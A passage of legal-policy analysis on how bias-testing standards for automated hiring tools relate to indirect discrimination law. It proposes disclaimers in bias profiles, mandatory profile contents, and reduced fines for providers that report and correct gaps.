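Good intentions do not excuse indirect discrimination. A gap within the tolerance can still count as a disadvantage, because the tolerance is not a legal threshold. The employer's applicants may also differ from those in the provider's test. Mittelstadt expects standards to provide ways to measure bias without deciding whether it is lawful, so a court should not treat a pass as an answer to that question.

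A judge or a claimant without statistical training may still give the result too much weight. The standard could reduce this risk by requiring every bias profile and set of instructions to state that a result within the tolerance does not show that the system's use is lawful. An auditor could quickly check that each document includes this statement.

If profiles regularly helped claimants, some providers would try to put as little in them as possible, just as some New York employers seem to have withheld their audits. A standard can limit this by listing what a profile must contain, so that omitting a required result breaches the standard. Legislators could also reduce the fines for providers that find a gap, report it and correct it promptly, while still letting people the tool rejected claim compensation.
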